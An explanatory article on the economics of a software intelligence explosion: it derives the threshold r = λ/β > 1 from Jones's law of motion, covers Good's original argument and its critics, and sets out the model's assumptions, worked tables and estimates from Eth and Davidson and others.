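# The threshold condition for self-accelerating automated software research

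## What the self-acceleration threshold is

The self-acceleration threshold is a condition from the theory of technological growth that determines whether artificial intelligence (AI) research would speed itself up once AI systems did all of it. Suppose AI systems do all the research that improves AI software, while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Better software then provides a larger workforce of AI researchers, which finds further software improvements. Progress accelerates if this workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find, and slows if it grows more slowly. The number r, which stands for the returns to research, measures this balance, and the threshold is r = 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone a "software intelligence explosion".

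### Good's claim and the gap in it

The British statistician I. J. Good made the original claim. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", and a note defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever moved. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the version that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes as the basic statement of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines,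 and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises give a series of machines, each better than the one that designed it, but the gains can shrink so fast that progress levels off. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. No machine in the series would then be more than about 21% better than the first.

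What the argument lacks is any account of how hard the next design problem is. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it has taken substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. If AI software is like this, a workforce twice as large may face a problem three times as hard, and then the explosion doesn't come. A version of the objection stands in the 1962 volume itself, in an editor's note under Good's essay: some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. (The editor was thinking of psychical research.)

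Chalmers rewrote Good's argument as numbered premises. The argument depends largely on the step from AI somewhat above the human level to AI far above it, and that step assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and grants that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. The self-acceleration threshold concerns much the same doubt, but is defined in terms of quantities that people can at least try to count: researchers, years of work, and the output of a given set of chips.

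### The vocabulary, with a bakery

In a bakery with one oven, the oven is like hardware, and the recipes and baking schedule are like software. In AI, hardware means the chips that programs run on. Software covers the design of the neural network, the training method, the data and the code around the finished model.

Software efficiency is how much work of a given quality a fixed amount of hardware can do. The efficiency of AI software has doubled many times. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the computing power image-recognition programs needed for the same results fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. The same chips could label eighteen times as many pictures, which is a little over four doublings in about five years. New abilities are harder to count in doublings, so Eth and Davidson count one as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as a doubling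 of efficiency would.

Research input is the amount of research labour at work at a given time. In AI, it is the number of researchers, human or artificial, measured in researcher-equivalents, so an AI system with the output of five people counts as five. Cumulative research input is the running total, so a hundred researchers working for ten years add 1,000 researcher-years to it. When research input has grown at a steady percentage rate for a long time, the cumulative total doubles as often as research input does, so it makes no difference which one is counted.

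Full automation means that AI systems can do every task in AI research without human input. This is a demanding condition. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, but in August they completed only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision.

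Under full automation, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who can then improve the software further. The thought experiment keeps hardware fixed partly because software can improve much faster. New chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues note, whereas a company can use improved AI systems in research almost immediately. In practice, the world's stock of chips is expected to grow, and Eth and Davidson think an intelligence explosion is, if anything, more likely than the fixed-hardware case implies.

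When the side of a square doubles from 1 metre to 2, its area doubles twice, from 1 square metre to 4. Every doubling of the side doubles the area twice because the area is the side raised to the power 2, and this 2 is the exponent. From area to side, the exponent is one half, since the area must double twice for the side to double once. Economists often calculate the same number from small changes and call it an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. A square with a side 1% longer has an area about 2% larger, so the elasticity is 2.

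The returns to research, r, are an exponent. Each time cumulative research input doubles, software efficiency doubles r times.

### Three chains of doublings

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, progress speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles software efficiency. If efficiency exactly doubles, the pace holds steady, and if it rises by less than that, the pace falls.

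To see why one doubling is the dividing line, suppose that on the day of full automation the field has accumulated 100 researcher-years of work and the chips can run 100 AI researchers. Doubling the total takes another 100 researcher-years, so the AI researchers need a year. The next three doublings take 200, 400 and 800 researcher-years, and r determines whether the workforce grows fast enough to keep up. For simplicity, the example assumes that better software goes into service only at the end of each doubling, and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work.

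| Work in this stage | Half a doubling (r = 0.5) | One doubling (r = 1) | Two doublings (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researcher-years | 100 researchers, 12 months | 100 researchers, 12 months | 100 researchers, 12 months |
| 200 researcher-years | 141 researchers, 17 months | 200 researchers, 12 months | 400 researchers, 6 months |
| 400 researcher-years | 200 researchers, 24 months | 400 researchers, 12 months | 1,600 researchers, 3 months |
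| 800 researcher-years | 283 researchers, 34 months | 800 researchers, 12 months | 6,400 researchers, 6 weeks |

If each stage yields half a doubling of efficiency, the workforce grows by about 41% while the work doubles, so each stage takes longer than the one before. With one doubling, the workforce grows as fast as the work, and every stage takes the same time. With two, the workforce quadruples while the work doubles, so each stage takes half as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. Even in the last, the first two doublings of efficiency take 100 researcher-years and the next two take 200. Research can accelerate while getting harder, as long as the difficulty rises more slowly than the workforce.

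Eth and Davidson define the threshold by how much research each doubling of efficiency requires. Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months, so progress speeds up. At the threshold, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, and the time per doubling stays constant.

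The threshold determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but progress could already be very fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ, once AI systems do expert-level research at running costs like today's. Progress could therefore jump to a very high speed at full automation and then slow down. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero eventually, as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, so even a software explosion would accelerate only while r stayed above 1.

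This model also differs somewhat from what Good had in mind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that improving efficiency alone produces more AI labour of the same quality, so he calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats the model as a rough lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Where the condition comes from

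Computer scientists were the first to write the loop down as equations, and their first equations did not account for ideas getting harder to find. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and he assumed that the rate of decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Adding as many artificial computer scientists as there are human ones would then cut the halving time to two years, and adding more would shorten it further. If ten million dollars a year were spent on such machines, his equations reached an "infinity point" in about 11 years, though he warned that infinities of this kind usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid.

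The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar infinity in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) by assuming that computers produce all new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and that every increment of knowledge multiplies that speed. He called the second assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. *Re: Hans Moravec*, a mailing-list post by the economist Robin Hanson (November 1999), quotes Hal Finney's similar objection to Moravec's mathematics: "Diminishing returns will kick in". Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) contains an early form of the threshold. It considers a quantity whose growth per unit of time equals its own size raised to some power. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1 sends the quantity to infinity at a finite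 date.

The allowance for ideas getting harder to find came from economics. Charles Jones built it into a growth model in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In that model, as Ord explains, a constant number of researchers can't sustain even exponential progress, and technology keeps growing exponentially only because the population does. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the economics of ideas to automated research in 2017, and Eth and Davidson did the same for AI software in 2025. Counting the AI systems themselves as the researchers turns Jones's model into a feedback loop, because better technology then directly enlarges the workforce. Ord traces that step back to Solomonoff and Moravec.

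## How research input turns into software efficiency

Jones's growth model contains one equation for research. It gives the speed of technological progress from the number of researchers and the level that technology has already reached. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion. Jones wrote it for the productivity of a whole economy, and other economists have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With A for software efficiency and L for research input, the law is

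dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount by which software efficiency rises per unit of time, and L^λ means L raised to the power λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

More researchers push the growth rate up. The progress already made pushes it down, because the easy gains have gone.

### The three constants

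Doubling the constant δ (delta) doubles the growth rate of software efficiency at any given L and A, but does not change r. When λ is 1, δ is the growth rate that a single researcher produces at A = 1, so if δ is 0.001 a year, 500 researchers starting from A = 1 make software efficiency grow at 50% a year. In AI research, δ covers whatever makes a researcher productive and stays the same over time, such as programming tools or access to chips for experiments.

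The duplication exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the possibility that doubling the number of researchers at one time less than doubles the rate of innovation (Jones, 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). For example, two teams at an AI company might unknowingly test the same change to a training method, in which case the second team adds nothing. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

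The idea-difficulty exponent β (beta) measures how fast proportional gains get harder. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a given staff can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. The rate stays the same if β is 0, halves if β is 1, and drops to a quarter if β is 2. For example, engineers may find that a training program leaves its chips idle half the time. Fixing that doubles efficiency, but they can do that only once, and the next doubling has to come from a less obvious improvement.

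Absolute gains behave differently from proportional ones, which makes β easy to misread. Suppose β is 0.5 and software efficiency has quadrupled. The same staff now adds twice as many units of efficiency per month as before, but the proportional growth rate of efficiency has halved because each unit is a smaller share of a larger total. Units get harder to add only when β is above 1.

### Why Jones added β

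Earlier growth models, such as Paul Romer's of 1990, did not allow for ideas getting harder to find. In those models, as Jones (1998) describes them in *Growth*, each unit of research effort raised the stock of knowledge by the same percentage, which is the law above with λ = 1 and β = 0. Growth is then proportional to the number of researchers, and since a growing population supplies more researchers, income per person should grow faster and faster.

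Romer's growth model predicts that growth speeds up as the number of researchers rises. The number of researchers rose considerably during the twentieth century, but income per person in the United States grew only slightly faster. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) puts its growth at 1.75% a year between 1870 and 1929 and 1.95% a year between 1950 and 1994. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) concluded that the prediction was inconsistent with the record of industrialised economies and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. When β is above zero, research gets harder as technology advances, so growth can stay steady while the number of researchers rises. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, while the population growth behind it comes from outside.

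Other economists soon offered a rival explanation that kept β at 0. A larger economy has more product lines, so its researchers may spread across them, leaving each line with the same number of researchers as before. Growth would then stay flat even though ideas were no harder to find. The two explanations are easier to distinguish using the record of a single product than using national statistics.

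This was one of the motives for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with progress in particular industries, products and firms. The paper splits growth into the effective number of researchers and research productivity, meaning the growth that each researcher produces. In the law with λ = 1, research productivity is δ / A^β, so it falls as A rises whenever β is positive. The paper found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones points out that if β had been 0, the growth rate of chip density would also have risen 18-fold, but it stayed at about 35% a year.

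The case studies are strong evidence against the rival explanation, at least for those products. They are weaker evidence about AI software, because β varies enormously between technologies.

### Adding up the research

The law gives the speed of progress at a single moment. To find how far a given amount of research takes software efficiency, one has to add up the progress over time, which means integrating the equation. Erdil and colleagues do it by moving everything that involves A to one side. Multiplying both sides of the law by A^(β−1) gives

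A^(β−1) × dA/dt = δ × L^λ

The rules of calculus give the rate of change of A^β as β × A^(β−1) × dA/dt, which is β times the left side. Multiplying both sides by β therefore gives

d(A^β)/dt = β × δ × L^λ

The right side no longer contains A, so it can simply be added up from the starting date, when software efficiency was A₀:

A^β = A₀^β + β × δ × ∫L^λ dt

The last term, ∫L^λ dt, adds up L^λ over all the time since the start. If λ is 1, this term is the number of researcher-years worked. The formula holds for any β except 0, where the logarithm of A replaces A^β.

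When λ is 1, each researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β, where A is software efficiency, however advanced the software is. Suppose β is 2 and A starts at 1. The first doubling raises A² from 1 to 4, an increase of 3. The second raises it from 4 to 16, an increase of 12, and the third requires an increase of 48. Each doubling therefore takes four times as many researcher-years as the one before. If β is 0.5, each takes only 41% more than the last. In general, the researcher-years needed grow by a factor of 2^β per doubling, so β is 1 in the case in Eth and Davidson's toy model where every doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

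When β is positive, exponential progress therefore needs a growing L, whether the extra researchers are people or AI systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress with fixed research labour accelerates only if a 1% higher A raises dA/dt by more than 1%, which requires a negative β.

### Why r equals λ divided by β

Suppose that research input grows at a constant rate g_L and software efficiency at a constant rate g_A. Since the growth rate of A equals δ × L^λ / A^β, that fraction must stay constant too, and so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. L^λ grows λ times as fast as L, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. Hence

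β × g_A = λ × g_L

and, after rearranging,

r = λ / β = g_A / g_L

(These are continuous growth rates, like interest compounded at every instant.) The returns to research are therefore a ratio of two exponents and, on this path, also a ratio of two growth rates. If L^λ grew faster than A^β, the growth rate of A would rise until difficulty, A^β, was growing as fast as L^λ, so a field with steadily growing staff tends towards this path.

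Suppose λ = 1 and the research staff doubles every four years. If β is 0.5, then r = 2, and software efficiency doubles every two years. After eight years, the staff is four times as large and the software is 16 times as efficient. If β is 2, then r = 0.5, and the same hiring only doubles efficiency over those eight years. Efficiency grows exponentially in both cases, so one can't tell from a smooth exponential trend whether r is above or below 1 without also knowing how fast the research staff grew.

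Moore's law is a rough example. Chip density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, or some 20 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Density therefore doubled nearly five times per doubling of research, which agrees with the value of about 0.2 that Jones gives for β. Ideas for chips got much harder to find, but r was still far above 1. For the US economy as a whole, Jones gives a β of about 3, which makes r about a third. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take an almost identical figure for r, 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7, so a doubling of research produced only about a seventh of a doubling in productivity.

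The values of β in these examples assume that λ is 1. When staff and efficiency grow at steady rates, researchers can estimate only the ratio r = λ/β from the data. If λ were 0.5, the β for the US economy would be 1.5 and r would still be about a third. To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need periods in which these growth rates changed.

The ratio of growth rates can be a badly wrong estimate of r when a field is off the steady path. A field with a constant staff and β = 1 still makes some progress every year, so dividing its growth rate by the staff's growth rate of zero gives infinity, even though r is at most 1 for any λ up to 1. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio works well when research input keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small, because progress then depends mainly on how long people have been working and hardly at all on how many there are.

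How long a field's growth takes to settle at its long-run rate depends on β. Jones considers an economy that is growing at 2% a year and has a long-run rate of 1%. Growth takes about 14 years to fall halfway to that rate if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. These times shrink in proportion as growth gets faster, and AI software improves far faster than national productivity. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a continuous growth rate of a little over 90% a year. At 100 times Jones's growth rates, his 203 years become about two, which is still a long time in AI research, where hiring and spending can change direction within months.

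### Two ways to double the total

Researchers usually say that software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research input. This is exact in some cases and approximate in others, because a field can double its cumulative researcher-years either by working longer or by employing more people.

Suppose 100 researchers work for ten years, and past gains are so large that A₀ is negligible. A^β is then proportional to L^λ × T, where T is the time worked. Keeping the same staff for twenty years instead doubles T and therefore A^β, so software efficiency doubles 1/β times. Employing 200 researchers for the original ten years multiplies A^β by 2^λ, so efficiency doubles λ/β times. Both plans use 2,000 researcher-years. The table shows the gains for β = 0.5 and includes the case of a staff that has grown exponentially throughout.

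| How the total rises from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years | Gain if λ = 1 | Gain if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same staff, twice as long | 2 doublings | 2 doublings |
| Twice the staff, same time | 2 doublings | 1 doubling |
| Staff growing exponentially | 2 doublings | 1 doubling |

Doubling the number of researchers and doubling the time they work give the same answer only when λ is 1. In the right-hand column, r is 1, exactly at the threshold, but measuring it by having a fixed staff work twice as long would give 2. The feedback loop depends on λ/β because better AI software adds researchers working in parallel, not more years of work.

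On the exponential path, the usual wording is exact for any λ because the staff and the total double together. Almost all of the total comes from recent years, and the total doubles because there are more people, as in the second row.

Even with λ = 1, counting research input from too late a date gives the wrong estimate of r. Suppose β is 0.5, so that r is 2, and each researcher-year adds 0.01 to the square root of A, which starts at 1. After 100 researcher-years the square root is 2 and A is 4. After 200 it is 3 and A is 9, so doubling the total input has produced only about 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Between 10,000 and 20,000 researcher-years, efficiency doubles 1.99 times, because the starting value hardly matters any more. Erdil and colleagues note that the relation would be exact if one could count from a time when A was practically zero and the same law already held, but few fields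 have such a history. It is also hard to know how far back is far enough, because that depends on β, which is what one is trying to measure.

### What the law assumes

The law treats λ and β as constants. Cunningham and colleagues let both vary, because a field can speed up for a while and then run into a bottleneck. A value of r from past AI research is an average over the efficiency levels software has already passed through. Using it to predict the next ten doublings assumes that later improvements get harder at the same rate as earlier ones did.

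The law also needs a single number for all software progress. Erdil and colleagues explain that this number is hard to construct because a new method may save more computing power in large programs than in small ones, or help with a narrow test and do little for a broader one. Researchers either track the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on one test, as OpenAI did for image recognition, or fit a statistical model that yields an average. Erdil and colleagues find neither approach completely satisfactory, but consider both better than having no measure. The choice affects the estimate of r, because if efficiency grows twice as fast on a narrow test as on a broad one, the same research staff appears to have twice the returns when measured on the narrow test.

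Measuring research input raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide whose work counts. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow group often grows much faster, so counting only that group makes r look lower. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but gave up, because the research behind it ranged from electric generators to LEDs and they couldn't build a data series that covered all of it.

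Real progress is also less smooth than the equation predicts. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, improved gradually for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues add random variation and jumps to the law to allow for this, but their estimates of λ, β and r then depend substantially on the kind of randomness they choose. They also report that in many fields, no available measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. The more likely explanation is that the records are short and the measures of input are poor, and any estimate of r has to rely on the same records.

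## How the condition r > 1 follows when AI does the research

The Jones law of motion applies whoever does the research. While people do it, research input L depends on hiring. Once AI systems do it, L is the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, which in the simplest case is proportional to software efficiency:

L = k × A

The constant k is the workforce, in researcher-equivalents, that the chips can run when A is 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models process). In a test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers if the models were as good as human experts and needed no more computing power than today's. If A is 1 for today's software, k is about 20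 million, and software twice as efficient could run the equivalent of about 40 million researchers on the same chips.

Putting kA in place of L in the law gives

dA/dt = δ × (kA)^λ × A^(1−β) = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c stands for δ × k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as software improves. If the two are equal, A^0 is 1 and the growth rate stays at c. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The condition for acceleration is therefore λ > β. Since β is positive, dividing both sides by β gives λ/β > 1, or r > 1.

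The same derivation appears in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a post that the research institute Epoch AI published to accompany the survey by Erdil and colleagues. One doubling of research input leads, through better software, to r further doublings of research input. When r is above 1, each doubling therefore leads to more than one further doubling.

The constant k affects how fast software improves, but not whether progress accelerates. A developer with ten times as many chips improves its software 10^λ times as fast at any given A, but it is on the same side of the threshold. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten either way in their estimate of the workforce. An error that large would greatly change how fast progress is at full automation, but not whether it then accelerates.

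"Accelerate" here means a rise in the proportional growth rate, not in the units of efficiency added per month. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same definition but also requires the rise to last, so a temporary spurt does not count as an explosion. With constant exponents, any acceleration lasts, because growth that speeds up at one level of A speeds up at every level.

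Tadepalli also interprets r − 1 as the percentage change in the growth rate from each additional 1% of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication. At r = 1.5, 1% more research raises the growth rate by 0.5%, and at r = 0.5, it lowers the rate by 0.5%.

### The race between 2^λ and 2^β

Comparing two successive doublings of software efficiency, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4, leads to the same condition. The added-up form of the law measures progress by effective research, ∫L^λ dt, which is researcher-years after allowing for duplication. The second doubling needs 2^β times as much effective research as the first. But the workforce at every point in the second doubling is twice as large as at the corresponding point in the first, so it supplies effective research 2^λ times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2^β / 2^λ, or 2^(β−λ), times as long as the first, and the same ratio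 holds for every later pair of successive doublings.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, so that r is 1.5. Each doubling needs 1.52 times as much effective research as the one before, but the doubled workforce does that research 1.87 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes just under five, the third about four, and the tenth four weeks. By the end of the tenth, the software is 1,024 times as efficient as at the start, and its growth rate is 8 times as high.

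| λ | β | r | Effective research needed for the next doubling | Rate at which the workforce supplies it | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.52 times as much | 1.87 times as fast | 81% as long |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.23 times as much | 1.37 times as fast | 90% as long |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.87 times as much | 1.87 times as fast | equally long |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.87 times as much | 1.52 times as fast | 123% as long |

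Two of these cases have an r of 1.5, but doubling times shrink by 19% in one and 10% in the other. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between them determines by how much. For a given r, more duplication (a lower λ) brings progress closer to a constant pace, whether it is speeding up or slowing down.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, base their simulations on a version of this rule with the exponent β − λα, where α allows for the computing power that experiments need. When α is 1, it is the same as the rule above. Chan and colleagues apply the rule above to averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and find that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. A λ above 1 is odd, because it means that doubling the staff more than doubles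 the pace of research, and Tadepalli's model rules it out. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the last.

### Why human-only research has a different threshold

A fixed human staff doesn't grow when software improves, so it supplies research no faster after each doubling, even though the next doubling needs 2^β times as much effective research. With β = 0.6, each doubling takes 52% longer than the one before, whereas with the AI workforce each took 19% less time. Progress with a fixed staff would accelerate only if β were below 0, meaning that each improvement made the next proportional improvement easier to find.

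In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) call that "fairly implausible", though not impossible. If it were true, a constant number of human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion without any automation. Some discoveries do make later ones easier, but Tadepalli points out that researchers can find each idea only once. For instance, they have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, so they can't make those gains again.

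The historical record is also evidence against a negative β, since β was positive for crops, the wider economy and even computer chips. These cases don't measure β for AI software directly, but AI software would have to differ from all of them for its β to be negative.

Automation therefore replaces the requirement β < 0 with β < λ. If λ is 0.9 and β is between 0 and 0.9, progress slows with a fixed human staff but accelerates with an AI workforce. The condition changes because the number of AI researchers grows with software efficiency. A larger but fixed staff, whether human or AI, would not have this effect. With λ = 0.9, a hundredfold increase in staff would raise the growth rate about 63-fold, but every doubling would still take 52% longer than the last.

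People might also keep working alongside the AI systems. Whitfill and Wu add the two groups together, so that L = H + kA, where H is the human staff. A 1% rise in A then raises L by less than 1%, because only the AI part grows. Progress accelerates once the AI share of total research input exceeds 1/r, which is two thirds when r is 1.5. Since H is fixed and A keeps growing, the AI share eventually passes any such threshold, so human staff can delay the acceleration but not prevent it. This holds only if AI can do every task that the humans do, and a task that only people can do is a more serious obstacle.

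### What the derivation assumes

The condition r > 1 is exact under the following assumptions, and it shifts when one of them fails.

- AI systems do all the research. If some tasks still need people, a fixed human staff can hold up the rest, which pushes towards slower progress.
- The stock of chips stays fixed. If it grows, the AI workforce grows faster than software efficiency does, which pushes towards acceleration.
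- Research gets a constant share of the chips. A rising share pushes towards acceleration until research has all of them, and a falling share pushes towards slower progress.
- Research input is proportional to software efficiency. If doubling A more than doubles the useful research that the chips can do, acceleration needs a lower r, and if it less than doubles it, acceleration needs a higher one.
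- The exponents λ and β stay constant. If β rises as the easy gains run out, r falls, which pushes towards slower progress.
- Research labour is the only scarce input. If research also needs experiments or new data that the AI workforce can't supply, additional researchers achieve less, which pushes towards slower progress.
- Better software goes to work immediately. If it takes months to train or deploy each new system, the workforce lags behind the software, which pushes towards slower progress.

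Epoch AI calls the fixed stock of chips a conservative assumption, meaning that it understates the case for an explosion. But Epoch also warns that the model overstates the case if experiments matter and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need. The derivation doesn't show which error is larger.

Whitfill and Wu include the share of chips that goes to research in the amount of computing each AI researcher needs, so a constant share of any size only changes k. A company that moved its chips from customers to research would immediately get a faster workforce of AI researchers, but it could raise the share from 50% to 100% only once, so this can't keep an acceleration going.

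For simplicity, the derivation starts from the day when AI does all the research tasks, but acceleration may not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, some research tasks always remain human-only, and progress can still accelerate on fixed hardware if their share shrinks fast enough.

It also measures all research in researcher-equivalents, which Tadepalli considers implausible for AI. If research labour were a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a brilliant one. If they can't, software that only runs more copies adds less research than L = kA implies. Chan and colleagues conclude that software that makes each AI researcher more able could add more than the equation implies.

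The exponents are unlikely to stay constant over a long acceleration, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much. Davidson and Houlden therefore set a ceiling on software efficiency and lower r by the same amount each time efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. They acknowledge that this rule could be too aggressive or too conservative. The law itself is also less certain when growth is fast. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could bring double-digit growth or higher.

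A developer would slow the loop, even if r were well above 1, by pausing for people to understand what the AI systems have found, check that new systems are safe or assess the legal risks. The scenario that Davidson and Houlden simulate has no such pauses.

### Eth and Davidson's argument

Eth and Davidson reach the threshold from r directly, without using λ and β. One doubling of software requires 1/r doublings of cumulative research. At r = 0.7, that is 1.43 doublings, which multiplies the total by 2.69. Each software doubling then needs 2.69 times as much research as the last, and since the workforce is twice as large, it takes 35% longer. At r = 3, each doubling needs 1.26 times as much research and takes 63% as long. The formula 2^(β−λ) gives the same results when λ is 1. In their toy model, r is about 0.63 if each doubling of software needs three times as many papers as the one before,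 and about 1.7 if it needs 1.5 times as many.

These calculations set λ to 1, which leaves out duplicated work. Eth and Davidson note that including it would bring the fast and slow paths closer together and leave the path at r = 1 unchanged. They expect AI systems to duplicate less work than people do, because a system can copy itself after drawing up a research plan and all the copies can share a database.

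Their definition of software also guarantees one of the assumptions listed above, that research input is proportional to software, because they count new abilities by how much AI work those abilities add. But r then has to be estimated in the same units, and the available data mostly record how much computing power it takes to train a system. Eth and Davidson reply that the computing power needed for training and for running has fallen at similar rates. In OpenAI's data on image recognition, efficiency doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running. That is one comparison in one field, and they treat an r above 1 for training as only a rough sign of an explosion. Epoch AI is similarly cautious, noting that neither training efficiency nor the amount of data a system needs is an exact match for the model.

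The argument also assumes that each doubling of research produces a fixed number of software doublings. Eth and Davidson give two theoretical reasons to expect this. First, although ideas get harder to find, each one tends to improve software by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. Second, if a field has many independent problems whose difficulty varies by factors of thousands or millions, each doubling of total work should solve about the same number of further problems.

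The first evidence offered is the experience curve, in which the cost of making a product falls by about the same percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. The pattern appears in shipbuilding and aerospace, and it has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But it concerns manufacturing, where workers and companies learn by making things, and it can easily arise by accident. If costs fall by a steady percentage every year, whatever the reason, and output grows by a steady percentage every year, a graph of one against the other shows the same relationship.

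The evidence from AI has a similar weakness. The efficiency of image-recognition programs and language models has grown roughly exponentially, and so have the number of AI researchers and the money they spend. But the computing power available to those researchers also grew exponentially, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it may have been the main cause of the progress. They call most of their support for the relationship "speculative or indirect" and say it is one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis. They still find the relationship substantially more plausible than the main alternatives. The national growth record gives it some support, since research effort and income per person both grew exponentially, at different rates.

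If the relationship holds, r can be estimated before full automation, because it relates software to the total amount of research, whether people or AI systems do it. Eth and Davidson can therefore use the record of human research to predict what AI researchers would achieve, provided that ideas get harder to find at the same rate for both. Their best guess from that record is that r is currently between about 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow. That range spans the threshold, and they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming hardware stays fixed and people do not prevent it.

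## The same condition in other notations

Eth and Davidson use the letter r for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Ord uses r for an exponent in a growth equation. Both put the threshold at r = 1, but the two numbers differ away from it, so a field with an r of 1.5 in one paper can have an r of 1.25 in the other. Other papers write the condition with elasticities or with φ (phi), which economists commonly use for the exponent on A in Jones's law.

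### Four forms of one inequality

Ord starts from a general equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where r determines how the speed of progress depends on A. He gets r = 1 + λ − β by applying Jones's law to an AI workforce running on fixed hardware. He argues that delays in the loop make the equation's most explosive results harder to reach, so he treats it as a starting point. Calling Ord's r the growth exponent and reserving r for λ/β helps keep the two meanings apart.

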